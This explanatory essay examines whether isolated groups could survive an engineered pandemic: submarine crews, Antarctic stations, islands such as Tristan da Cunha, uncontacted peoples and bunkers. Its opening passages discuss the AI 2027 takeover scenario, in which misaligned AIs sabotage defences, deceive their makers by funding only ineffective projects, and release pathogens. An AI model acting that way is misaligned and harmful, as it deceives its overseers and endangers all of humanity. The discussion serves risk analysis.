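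Buterin expects the sequencing to catch several pathogens released together, and even chemicals that become dangerous only in combination. He lists three conditions for this to work: Consensus-1 must not control the local bodies responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not have persuaded people that they need no defences. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

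Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Buterin in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare defences in time. But in the story, the only superintelligent AIs are misaligned, meaning their aims differ from those their makers intended, and they have used their lead to keep rivals from emerging. The companies that might have built Buterin's protective devices depend on these AIs, which would sabotage any defence that could stop them.

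Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people might catch the AIs doing this. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare them with the AIs' list. A good idea missing from the AIs' list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs could fund many impressive defence projects and leave out only those that would work, and that people would never agree on whether the omissions proved anything. He pointed out that OpenAI does not do most of what outside experts would want about concentrated power, and that few people treat this as evidence of a plot. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort, but remained more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

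They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson answered that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so a six-month delay might not matter.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong within his story, where trusted but hostile AIs run the research, but weaker if defences are in place before those AIs exist. Esvelt and his colleagues were recommending sequencing in 2023, and air filters can be installed without the help of a superintelligence. The AIs would have to shut down or corrupt defences that people already understood, which is riskier for them than failing to invent new ones. But governments may not build these defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, noted in the same discussion that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences.

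Kokotajlo suspects that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the story, and could look more like a messy war than a single decisive strike. He attributed the neatness partly to the need to keep the story short, and still thought humanity's prospects in such a war were grim. But a messy war would give people warning, so islands could turn ships away and families could go to their shelters.

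Buterin and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about whether the pathogens would infect almost everyone. Billions of people would survive if Buterin is right, but only those who were already cut off would survive if Kokotajlo is. The missing filters and sensors would have made no difference to those isolated survivors.

### Species that disease has wiped out

Disease has rarely been the main cause of an animal extinction. The best-known case among mammals is Maclear's rat, which lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Black rats arrived on a ship in 1899, and the native species was gone within about five years. In 2008, Wyatt and colleagues tested museum specimens and found that some native rats caught after the ship arrived had a parasite that black rats carry, while none caught earlier did. The timing fits disease well, although black rats would also have competed with the native ones.

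Chytrid, a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians, has done far more damage. Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of about 500 species and that 90 of these were probably extinct. Other researchers have disputed their methods, but few doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species.

These cases seem to contradict the idea that an epidemic dies out as the population thins, before it kills everyone. De Castro and Bolker reviewed the theory in 2005 and found several ways a disease could still drive a species extinct. Two stood out in real cases: the population was already small, or the disease had a reservoir, meaning another host or a place in the environment where it could persist.

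Disease could wipe out the native rats of Christmas Island because the whole species lived on that one island and black rats could carry the parasite without dying out themselves. Similarly, the chytrid fungus can infect the last members of a rarer frog species because it survives in other frogs that tolerate it.

Humans do not fit the first condition, because there are billions of them on every continent and on thousands of islands. A disease that lived only in people would also lose its hosts as they died. The danger would be greater if it survived in animals or in people who carried it without falling ill. Survivors could then be exposed to it years after the outbreak, as in the example with a constant yearly risk. To threaten all of them, those animals or carriers would have to be present wherever survivors lived.

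People can also act on a warning, which rats and frogs cannot. As the fungus spread through Panama, conservationists moved Panamanian golden frogs into captivity. Nobody has seen one in the wild for years, but the species survives in closed breeding centres. This is encouraging for people relying on a shelter, but the frogs have keepers who bring them food from outside, and people in a shelter might not have such help.

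### Mirror bacteria

The most serious challenge to protection by distance would come from mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known life uses the same form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and its DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for both.

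In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to make one themselves, and most were initially sceptical that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go largely unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The authors could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

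In that case, the bacteria would not need people to survive. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by two of the same authors, describes the environment as a continuous source of infection. A quarantine like American Samoa's works because the disease travels with people, and patrols can stop their boats. Patrols could not stop animals from bringing in bacteria. A group that left its shelter after ten years might find the world more dangerous than when it went in. The infection could also kill crops and livestock, so an island that fed itself might lose its food supply even if everyone on it stayed healthy.

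This does not show that mirror bacteria would kill everyone, and Adamala and colleagues do not claim that it does. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes a warning from the accompanying technical report about driving "vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction", and humans are not obviously a vulnerable species. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on, and might invade only certain ecosystems. They could also spread slowly enough for people to respond. Adamala and colleagues thought drugs and resistant crops very unlikely to stop the bacteria worldwide, but allowed that countermeasures might give limited or local protection, which might be enough for a small group.

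All of these judgements are uncertain, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The concern about immunity has some experimental support, because mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. The claims about whole ecosystems rest much more on inference.

The warning estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away when it appeared. The Think Global Health article gives a range of 10 to 30 years and reports that, as far as its authors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), gives a similar estimate of a few decades and argues that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment and defence may be impossible afterwards. Another RAND paper, *Principles for Communicating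 the Risks of Mirror Life* by Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), reports that governments had still not set out any policy by July 2026.

By these estimates, mirror bacteria would come too late for the mid-2030 attack in *AI 2027*, unless the story's AIs sped up the research. If someone did make them, the survivors' main problem would be living in a contaminated world. Distance might give an island several extra years, but its people would need protection that still worked once the bacteria arrived.

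## Submarine crews, Antarctic stations, remote islands and uncontacted peoples

Unlike mirror bacteria, an ordinary contagious disease needs a carrier to reach remote people, and the carrier is nearly always a visitor. Almost every isolated group has visitors, such as people arriving on a relief ship or loggers. A group's safety depends on how rarely visitors come and how long its members could live without them. Few groups do well on both counts, because those that can shut themselves off completely for months usually live on stored food.

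### Submarine crews

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) counts 130 to 150 active nuclear-powered submarines, about half of them American. These figures are approximate. The paper lists about 75 in the US Navy, while *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) lists 59.

Navies keep the number of submarines at sea secret. Turchin and Green guess 35 to 70, but they assume ten in a table in the same paper. Crews range from about 100 people to the 155 on an American Ohio-class missile submarine. That would put between 3,500 and 11,000 people at sea on 35 to 70 submarines, or about 1,000 on ten.

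A missile submarine on patrol avoids all contact to stay hidden. It makes its own oxygen and fresh water, and its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years without refuelling, but its food runs out long before that. Beckstead, citing the US Navy, says patrols can last more than 90 days underwater, and Turchin and Green think an Ohio-class submarine could last three to six months.

Most crews would have less time than that, because they would already have eaten some of their food when the pandemic began. If patrols last 90 days and boats leave at regular intervals, the average boat at sea has 45 days of food left. The crew that sailed most recently has the most food but is also the most likely to have brought the disease aboard. After 80 days at sea, a crew is almost certainly healthy but has only ten days of food left. Half rations would double the time left, and some boats carry a reserve, but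 no crew could wait for years.

Submariners listen for orders by radio, so they would probably learn of a catastrophe before they docked, or suspect one when the messages stopped. They could then head for somewhere other than their home port. Wherever they landed, they would have to start farming or fishing almost at once.

Submarine crews are the right age for hard work, but a crew that came ashore alone would have few potential mothers. *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of research on isolated groups, describes the submariners studied as mostly young men. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010 and chose 50 for the Ohio class in 2016. Each of the 18 boats had two crews, so that was one or two women per crew, and at least half of the crews were ashore at any time. The number of women has grown since then, and in 2024 the Navy commissioned the USS New Jersey, its first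 submarine designed for a mixed crew. But men still greatly outnumber women in every large submarine fleet.

A submarine's crew is most exposed to infection when it is in port. In October 2020, British newspapers reported more than 30 cases of COVID-19 among the crew of HMS Vigilant, a missile submarine, after it stopped at an American naval base in Georgia.

### Merchant ships, trawlers and space crews

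Many more people are at sea on merchant ships. The shipping industry estimated in 2021 that about 1.9 million seafarers worked in the world's merchant fleet, just over 1% of them women. A typical cargo ship has a crew of about 20 and reaches a port every few weeks. The crew could catch fish to add to their food supplies, but they couldn't stay at sea for long without fuel and spare parts.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green see ships mainly as a danger to other survivors. Thousands are at sea at any time, and some could drift or sail for months after a catastrophe with infected people on board. Islanders could not easily tell whether an approaching ship's crew was healthy.

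A 2020 outbreak on a fishing trawler showed that even a crew isolated at sea may not know how an infection reached them. The Argentine trawler Echizen Maru returned to port with sick men after 35 days at sea, and 57 of its 61 crew tested positive for COVID-19. All of them had tested negative before sailing and had spent 14 days in quarantine at a hotel in Ushuaia. A health official quoted by Dawn said it was hard to establish how they had caught it, since they had had no contact with dry land. The official mentioned only one outside link, the delivery of supplies.

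The order of events makes the outbreak less mysterious. The Maritime Executive's *Weeks After Heading Out to Sea, Fishing Crew Catches COVID-19* (2020) reports that the men were tested in Buenos Aires in late May, then flew to Ushuaia and went into quarantine. The tests could not have detected an infection caught on the plane or at the hotel. COVID-19 typically takes about five days to pass from one person to the next, so a chain of mild cases lasting the 49 days of quarantine and fishing would have needed only about ten people. The local authorities planned antibody tests on the whole crew to estimate when each man had caught the virus, according to OnCuba News, but nobody has shown that it spread this way, and how it came aboard remains unexplained.

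Polarjournal's *Mysterious COVID-19 cases on fishing vessels* (2020) describes another such case that July on the American Triumph, whose entire crew went straight from the dock at Seward, Alaska, to isolation in Anchorage. Once a respiratory virus is on a ship, the crew can do little to avoid it. In March 2020, COVID-19 spread on the Greg Mortimer, a cruise ship returning from Antarctica, and 59% of the 217 people on board eventually tested positive.

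Astronauts are the most isolated people, but usually only about ten are in orbit, on the International Space Station and China's Tiangong. They depend on cargo flights for food and have at most several months' supply. They could return in their capsules without a rescue spacecraft, but they would land in whatever conditions the pandemic had left. Astronauts have also carried infections into space. Wally Schirra, who commanded Apollo 7 in 1968, developed a cold within a day of launch. Space agencies now quarantine crews before launch.

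### Antarctic stations in winter

Antarctica has far fewer people in winter than in summer. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, a study of Antarctic workers during COVID-19, puts the usual summer workforce at around 4,000. Nearly 74,000 tourists also visited in the 2019–20 season. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a study of regional responses to the pandemic, reports at least 1,000 people at 38 stations in the winter of 2020, an average of about 26 per station.

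These small groups spend most of the year alone. At Zhongshan Station, a Chinese team of 18 men stayed for ten months after the summer staff left in February 2014. *Vagal predominance correlates with mood state changes of winter-over expeditioners* covers 14 of them, aged 22 to 52, with an average age of about 30. Most countries now send women too, though usually fewer women than men. A few Argentine and Chilean bases have also housed families, and the first known birth in Antarctica was at Argentina's Esperanza Base in 1978.

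Winter isolates an Antarctic station more strictly than any island government could, because for months ships and aircraft normally cannot reach it. Nobody can leave, either. If a pandemic started in May and the relief ship did not come in December, the people at the station would have escaped the disease but would be stuck on a continent where they cannot grow crops outdoors.

In 1969 the men at Adelaide Island, a British base off the Antarctic Peninsula, lived mostly on packaged and tinned food, along with bread they baked daily and occasionally some thawed meat. They melted ice for water and relied on fuel for heat. Modern stations depend on deliveries just as much. They stock enough supplies for the winter, and some keep a reserve in case a relief ship fails to arrive, so a small party might stretch its food well into a second year.

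People at some coastal stations could also hunt. Twenty-two members of Ernest Shackleton's expedition survived for over four months on Elephant Island in 1916, living largely on seals and penguins. However, most penguins and other birds leave Adelaide Island at the end of summer. The French–Italian station Concordia has no wildlife and is about 1,000 km from the nearest coast. Even people who hunted successfully would eventually need to travel north, most likely by repairing or building a boat.

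The attack in *AI 2027* happens in mid-2030, during the southern winter, when most Antarctic stations would be closed to visitors. Their staff might well escape the pathogens, but by then the story's robots are already covering the icecaps with factories, so there would be robots near the stations.

### Colds after 17 weeks alone

Colds at Antarctic bases usually died out within a few weeks of the last visitor and returned with the relief ship, as doctors had long believed. *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base after seventeen weeks of complete isolation* (Allen, Bradburne and colleagues, 1973) describes an exception at Adelaide Island in 1969. Allen was the medical officer and fell ill in the outbreak.

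When the last aircraft left on 18 March, 14 healthy men aged 21 to 35 remained at the base. For 17 weeks nobody had a cold. Two of the men left with dog teams at the end of June and stayed healthy for the six months they were away. On 14 July one of the other 12 developed a cold, which spread. The paper reports six of the 12 falling ill in its summary but eight in its results section. One of the doubtful cases was a man who had just returned from a field trip and may have strained himself in the cold air.

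The outbreak looked very much like an infection passing from man to man. Bad weather had kept most of the men crowded into the main hut for the two weeks before it began. Of the four men who had few or no symptoms, two worked together in a separate hut and shared a sleeping cubicle, and a third worked at night and slept during the day.

An ordinary chain of infection could not have lasted 17 weeks among only 14 men. If each man passed the cold on after three days, the chain would have needed about 40 men. If the cause was a virus, it must have survived in some other way.

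Allen and colleagues considered three possibilities:

- The base had five husky dogs, but other research in Antarctica had failed to find that dogs carried human colds.
- At midwinter the men had opened new boxes and put on suits with used handkerchiefs in the pockets. This was three weeks before the first cold, which is too long for a normal incubation period, and the two men who left soon afterwards stayed well.
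- One of the men could have carried the virus in his nose or throat since March without symptoms. The outbreak began four days after a sharp drop in temperature, which might have set it off, though the team admitted that evidence for this in adults was weak.

Researchers in England could not identify a cause. They put nasal washings from the sick men into the noses of ten volunteers, and only one developed even a doubtful cold. Antibody tests found no sign of the viruses tested for. But the samples had spent ten weeks on a ship at 4 °C, so any virus might have died. The team also had no practical way to test for rhinoviruses, which, by an estimate they cited, cause up to 50–60% of upper respiratory infections in adults.

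Later research made the third explanation more plausible. Throughout the winter of 1978, researchers at the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole took throat swabs from healthy young adults who were cut off there for eight and a half months. *Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole* (1981) reports that they kept finding parainfluenza viruses, which cause colds and similar illnesses, in people with and without symptoms. Respiratory illness broke out twice, after 10 and 29 weeks of isolation. These findings show that people can still shed a respiratory virus long after they should have recovered, though they don't prove that a silent carrier started the colds at Adelaide Island.

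A long period without illness is good evidence that a group is uninfected, but not proof, because a crew that had been healthy for four months could still make islanders ill.

A comparison at McMurdo, the main American station, found little sign that isolation weakens people's resistance, although the South Pole study might suggest that it does. In 1976 researchers followed 64 men who had just spent six months in isolation and 136 who had just arrived from the United States. Over 36 days, 39% of the first group and 43% of the second reported colds, according to *Rhinovirus infections in an isolated antarctic station* (1989). Six months of isolation is evidently very different from the decades without a disease that made outbreaks on Niue and Rotuma so deadly.

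### COVID-19 at the stations

Antarctica stayed free of COVID-19 for most of 2020. National programmes cut their activities to a minimum and quarantined new arrivals. Station staff had no direct contact with visiting crews. They left cargo untouched for 72 hours and disinfected it before handling it.

The virus first reached a station in December 2020, when 36 people tested positive at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins base, 26 of them soldiers and the rest maintenance workers. Liggett, Frame and colleagues (2024), in *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism*, put the eventual number at 58 and list several later outbreaks:

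| Station | Date | People infected |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardo O'Higgins (Chile) | December 2020 | 58 |
| Princess Elisabeth (Belgium) | December 2021 | 16 of a group of 25 |
| Esperanza (Argentina) | January 2022 | 24 |
| McMurdo (United States) | by November 2022 | about 10% of staff |
| Dumont d'Urville (France) | November 2022 | 20 of 21 |

New Zealand's Scott Base also had cases in January 2023. All 25 researchers at Princess Elisabeth were fully vaccinated, and their outbreak began a week into the expedition. None of the national programmes had reported a death from COVID-19 by the time of the paper, partly because staff tend to be young and must pass a medical exam before they travel.

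Every outbreak in the table fell in the Antarctic spring or summer, when people were arriving. The outbreaks show how quickly a virus spreads once someone brings it into a station, but not that it can reach one in midwinter. Liggett and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to isolate a patient properly in such cramped quarters, and there is no intensive care on the continent. COVID-19 infected all but one person at Dumont d'Urville, so only that person would have survived if the virus had killed everyone it infected.

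The season when a pandemic began would therefore matter a great deal. In January, Antarctica would have several thousand workers and far more tourists, with ships and planes arriving all the time. In June, it would have about a thousand people, whom nobody could reach for months.

### Tristan da Cunha and Pitcairn

Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is the best known of the remote islands whose people grow and catch much of their own food. It has no airstrip, and the nearest inhabited island, Saint Helena, is more than 2,100 km away. Between 200 and 300 people live there, in families that include old people and schoolchildren. They grow potatoes, keep sheep and cattle, and catch fish and lobsters. Ships from Cape Town bring fuel, medicine and other goods several times a year.

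The islanders of Tristan da Cunha have managed without regular deliveries before. By some accounts, no ship called there between 1909 and 1919, when a British warship brought news of how the First World War had ended. The community was smaller then and used to living without diesel and imported medicine. Today's islanders would struggle to adjust, but they would have potato crops and working boats.

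Distance kept COVID-19 off the world's most remote inhabited island, according to *Alerta por hantavirus en la isla habitada más remota del mundo* (2026), an Argentine news report from Info San Pedro. A cruise ship carrying hantavirus, a deadlier disease, still reached the island.

A passenger died on 11 April 2026 aboard the Dutch ship Hondius, which was sailing from southern Argentina. Three days later the ship arrived at Tristan, where it stayed for two days. Passengers went on guided walks and visited the museum and the pub, and three of them met the children at the island's school. On 16 April, 110 passengers landed on nearby Nightingale Island. At least 29 passengers left the ship at Saint Helena on 24 April.

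Nobody knew at the time that the dead man had been infected with a hantavirus. People usually catch hantaviruses from the urine or droppings of infected rodents, but this was the Andes virus, the only one known to spread between people. The World Health Organization did not hear about the illness on the ship until 2 May, more than two weeks after the visit to Tristan. By 4 May it had counted seven confirmed or suspected cases and three deaths (WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026)). The outbreak lasted about six weeks, with at least three deaths and a dozen confirmed infections, according to NL Times' *Dutch expedition ship Hondius resumes cruises after fatal hantavirus outbreak* (2026).

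Tristan's administrator, Philip Kendall, at first told the islanders there were no known cases among them and no great reason to worry. On 8 May the Hungarian news site 24.hu, citing Reuters, reported one possible case on the island (*A világ egyik legelszigeteltebb szigetén is lehet hantavírussal fertőzött beteg*, 2026). The passengers certainly went ashore, and some may have been infectious, though a suspected case is weak evidence that the virus reached the island. The Andes virus spreads poorly between people, but a virus that spread as easily as influenza could have infected much of the island's population before anyone thought of quarantine.

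Such a small place also faces threats other than disease. In 1961 a volcanic eruption forced all 264 islanders to leave for Britain, and most returned two years later. They might not have survived without ships and a country willing to take them in.

Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, is even smaller. It has about 40 inhabitants, many of them past the age of having children. They fish and grow fruit and vegetables, but get their fuel and much of their food from a New Zealand supply ship. Mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled the island in 1790 with a group of Polynesian men and women. The island fed them well enough for the 18 years before the crew of an American sealing ship became the first outsiders to meet them. By then only one mutineer was still alive on the island, with a group of women and many children. Most of the men had died in fights with each other rather than from disease.

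### Larger islands

Turchin and Green's ideal refuge would have between 100 and 1,000 people, fertile land and a good harbour. It would be several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and have no airstrip. An airstrip would let people reach the refuge quickly, but it would also let infections in. They think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would meet all their requirements, which also include protection from tsunamis.

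If disease is the only threat, many more islands are worth considering. New Zealand and Iceland have farms, fisheries, power stations and hospitals, and enough people to keep them running. In 2019 Boyd and Wilson compared 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. Any of them would be far better placed to rebuild than Tristan da Cunha.

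These countries are much less isolated in normal times. New Zealand had nearly four million overseas visitors in 2019. Its government closed the border to most visitors in March 2020, after the COVID-19 virus had arrived, and then eliminated the virus for a while. If a disease killed nearly everyone, a country that closed its border late might not be able to recover in this way. A large island could be an excellent refuge if its government closed the border in time, but a disease that spread unnoticed would probably arrive before then.

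Some islands fall between these extremes, with hundreds or a few thousand people and little traffic, such as those on the edges of Fiji that seem to have escaped influenza in 1918. Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with no airstrip, reported its first cases of COVID-19 only in December 2022. Its people eat a lot of fish and coconuts but also rely on imported rice and flour. There are enough of these islands that a ship would be unlikely to bring the disease to all of them at once.

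### Avian influenza in the far south

Border controls can't stop birds from carrying a virus to remote islands. In October 2023 the British Antarctic Survey found H5N1 avian influenza in brown skuas on Bird Island, off South Georgia. The skuas had probably caught it in South America and brought it back. The virus then spread to other seabirds and to seals, and within months it reached the Antarctic Peninsula. In late 2024 it appeared on the Crozet and Kerguelen islands in the southern Indian Ocean, and genetic comparisons suggested it had come from South Georgia, thousands of kilometres to the west. A year later, Australian officials confirmed it in elephant seals on uninhabited Heard Island.

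Turchin and Green had listed migratory birds among the weaknesses of island refuges. These outbreaks show that wildlife can carry a virus to some of the world's most remote islands within about two years, without a ship. The outbreaks cut the number of breeding female elephant seals at South Georgia's largest colonies by nearly half.

None of the scientists living on these islands is known to have caught the virus. People rarely catch H5N1, and the strains that have infected them have not spread easily between people. So the outbreaks are not an example of a human pandemic reaching an isolated group through animals. Antarctic authorities have worried that visitors would infect penguins or seals with COVID-19, but Liggett and colleagues write that nobody has shown this to have happened.

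It is unclear how often a disease could spread across an ocean among wild animals and also cause a lasting epidemic in people. If one did, distance would protect Tristan da Cunha much less, because the island has large seabird colonies. People at an inland station such as Concordia would still be safe, at least until they ran out of food.

### Uncontacted peoples

Some Indigenous peoples refuse contact with outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries. About 95% are in the Amazon, including 124 groups in Brazil. Eight are in Asia and the Pacific, including two on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. The organisation, which campaigns for their rights, counted at least 70 in 2000. It attributes the increase to better evidence, such as government monitoring and reports from Indigenous neighbours. The total would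 be as many as 225 if it included groups whose existence is less certain.

Nobody knows how many people are in the 196 uncontacted groups. Some groups have only a few members, while the largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750. If the average were 50, the total would be about 9,800, but that average is a guess. Many of the groups belong to larger peoples, some of whom live in regular contact with outsiders.

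Uncontacted peoples have two advantages over every crew and polar station. Their communities include men, women and children, and they already live without deliveries. They hunt and gather, and some also keep gardens. Most have metal tools that they traded for, took from neighbouring settlements or found washed up on shore. Losing these tools would make life harder, but their ancestors lived without them.

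Uncontacted peoples are less isolated than their name suggests. According to Survival International, some groups have never been seen, while others occasionally meet their neighbours or raid nearby villages. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil seem to have regular dealings with other uncontacted people. Outsiders also keep entering uncontacted groups' land. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and drug traffickers more than 30%, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six.

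Contact with outsiders has often been catastrophic for isolated peoples. Survival International says that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon. It is a campaign group with good reason to stress the danger, but similar losses appear throughout the history of the Americas. Violence has also destroyed whole communities. When outsiders contacted the Akuntsu in 1995, gunmen hired by ranchers had left only seven of them alive, and today there are three.

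Uncontacted peoples might be at less of a disadvantage in an engineered pandemic than they are with existing diseases, because if the disease were new to everyone, outsiders would be no more immune to it than they are. A sick logger would still be deadly to an uncontacted group, but he would also be deadly to his own town, and before long few loggers would be left to enter the forest.

Beckstead thought it would be very hard for a catastrophe to kill all uncontacted peoples at once, at least if it was the kind that refuges could help people survive. That seems right for a disease that spreads only through ordinary human contact. But about 26 of the groups live in a single area on the border between Brazil and Peru, so an infection that reached one of them might reach others nearby.

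### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese are the most isolated of the uncontacted peoples that Survival International counts. They live on North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal about the size of Manhattan, and get their food from the island and the sea around it. Nobody has been able to count them, so estimates of their number range from a few dozen to a few hundred. A few days after the tsunami of December 2004, a man on the island aimed an arrow at an Indian Coast Guard helicopter.

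The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island have turned away visitors for at least 140 years. Indian officials repeatedly tried to contact them from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the islanders sometimes accepted coconuts but often shot arrows. In 2006 they killed two men whose fishing boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary, on his second attempt to land.

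Outsiders have sometimes broken the isolation of the Sentinelese. In 1880 a British colonial officer took six of them to Port Blair, the nearest colonial settlement, where they quickly fell ill. Two adults died, and he sent the four children home with presents. Nobody knows whether the children brought an infection back with them, or whether the gift-giving visits of the last century ever caused an outbreak. Other peoples in the Andaman Islands lost most of their population after contact, but the Sentinelese are still there. Turchin and Green write that if the rest of humanity disappeared, they "might well continue their existence without change."

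The Sentinelese depend on outsiders staying away, whether out of respect for their isolation or fear of their arrows. In 2025 a would-be influencer landed on North Sentinel Island and left without meeting anyone. In a pandemic, a boat full of refugees might be harder to drive away than a single tourist.

### How isolation and endurance compare

The population figures below are approximate, and those for submarines and the Sentinelese are little better than guesses.

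| Group | People | Ages and sexes | Usual time without outside contact | Food if deliveries stopped | Usual route back into contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 1,000–11,000 | mostly young men | about 3 months | 3–6 months from a full load | return to port |
| Merchant ships | up to 1.9 million | working-age, about 99% men | days to weeks | weeks to months, plus fish | port calls |
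| Space crews | about 10 | adults of both sexes | months | several months at most | crew changes, landing |
| Antarctica in winter | about 1,000 | mostly adults, more men than women | 6–10 months | perhaps a year or more | relief ships and aircraft |
| Tristan da Cunha | 200–300 | families | weeks to months | local crops, livestock and fish | supply and cruise ships |
| Pitcairn | about 40 | few children, many older people | weeks | gardens and fish | supply ship |
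| New Zealand, Iceland | 5 million; 400,000 | whole societies | none | farms and fisheries | daily flights |
| Sentinelese | dozens to hundreds | families | years | already self-sufficient | intruders |
| Other uncontacted groups | a few to 750 each | families | varies widely | already self-sufficient | neighbours, loggers, miners |

Submariners, people wintering in Antarctica and astronauts are well isolated but could not survive indefinitely where they are. New Zealand and Iceland could feed themselves for generations, but the disease might arrive before they closed their borders. Tristan is better isolated than either and could probably feed itself, although the Hondius showed that its safety depends heavily on who happens to be on the next ship. The Sentinelese and the most secluded forest peoples combine isolation with a secure food supply better than anyone else, but each group is small.

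A submarine crew running out of food could try to join people who grow their own. A nuclear submarine could reach Tristan from almost any ocean within about three weeks, carrying young adults who had been healthy for months. The islanders would have to decide whether to let the crew land, and the colds at Adelaide Island and the visit of the Hondius would give them good reasons to make the crew wait offshore.

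## Bunkers and purpose-built refuges

People who build bunkers isolate themselves on purpose, unlike submariners and islanders, so they can choose their stores, air supply and companions. But a bunker protects only people who enter before catching the disease, and nearly all bunkers rely on stored food, so the occupants eventually have to come out.

### Four kinds of shelter

Most bunkers are much less ambitious than a refuge, which has to survive a global catastrophe and then help with the recovery.

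| Type | Built against | Air filtered for microbes? | Stores | Inside in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bunker | war, fallout, storms, unrest | some sellers claim so | 6 months to 5 years, as advertised | only if the owners leave home early |
| Government bunker | nuclear attack on leaders | probably in some | mostly secret | staff on duty would be; others need warning |
| National civil-defence shelter | bombs, fallout, poison gas | often | months at most | within days, after mixing with other people |
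| Refuge for recovery | any global catastrophe | yes, in the stricter designs | a year or more, or home-grown | yes, if people always live there |

The figures for private bunkers come from companies that sell them. Beckstead reports that one American firm, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. Another, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012. It charged $50,000 a place and promised a year's food and a vault of frozen sperm and eggs.

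The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers such as Mount Weather and Raven Rock to keep a government running after a nuclear strike. Their managers have since begun to consider pandemic influenza, but much about the bunkers is still secret. Governments know how to filter a building's air. The National Academies, which advise the US government, describe a building with two protected floors. Engineers sealed as many leaks as they could and pumped in filtered air to keep the pressure higher than outside. Anyone who might be contaminated had to enter through a decontamination air lock.

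Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population. Beckstead says the shelters hold 4.5 months of food and basic fuel, but that figure may describe national reserves, which are mostly in warehouses and tanks elsewhere. Finland has shelters for most of its people, and building owners have 72 hours to get them ready. According to *The four pillars*, a biological defence plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, the shelters in both countries can withstand biological and chemical threats, but they cover only about 0.2% of the world's population.

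Refuges for recovery are still mostly hypothetical. In 2007 Jason Matheny, who studied ways to reduce extinction risk, wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge. Private bunkers have multiplied since then, but most stand empty until an emergency.

### Getting inside before the disease does

People would usually have longer to reach a bunker in a pandemic than in a nuclear missile attack, which might leave them only minutes, but they could bring the infection in with them. If 1% of the population is infected without symptoms when the doors close, a random group of eight has a 92% chance of being free of infection. The chance falls to 37% for a group of 100 and to almost zero for a group of 1,000, the capacity of a Vivos shelter.

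Large shelters could quarantine newcomers in separate rooms, much as American Samoa quarantined ship passengers. A few weeks of quarantine would reveal a disease that makes people ill within days, but not one that takes three years to cause symptoms. Against the silent pathogens of *AI 2027*, a bunker would save only people who had moved in before the pathogens began to spread.

Keeping a refuge permanently occupied would solve much of this problem. Suppose one crew lives there for T months until another replaces it, nobody visits in between, and a disease spreads unnoticed for L months. The chance that the crew went in before the first infection anywhere is

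1 − L/T,

as long as L is shorter than T. With year-long shifts and two months of silent spread, the chance is 83%. Two refuges that changed crews six months apart would always have one crew that had been inside for at least six months. Neither could rely on its crew being healthy if the silent period lasted three years, and few people would volunteer for shifts longer than that.

### The case for refuges

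The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008) that a disaster could leave just over or just under the number of people needed for humanity to survive. A small group with its own supplies might then prevent extinction. He suggested populating a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and including the tools they use, because he thought a hundred people could not restart industry or run modern machinery, and perhaps could not even support a farming society.

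Hanson had also proposed a refuge that permanently housed as few as 100 people. Matheny took up the idea in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) and noted estimates that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas and Polynesia. In a 2014 paper, the philosopher Karim Jebari applied a principle from safety engineering. Engineers put barriers between parts of a system so that one failure cannot destroy all of it, even if they did not foresee the cause. Jebari proposed continuously occupied, self-sufficient underground refuges as such a barrier for humanity.

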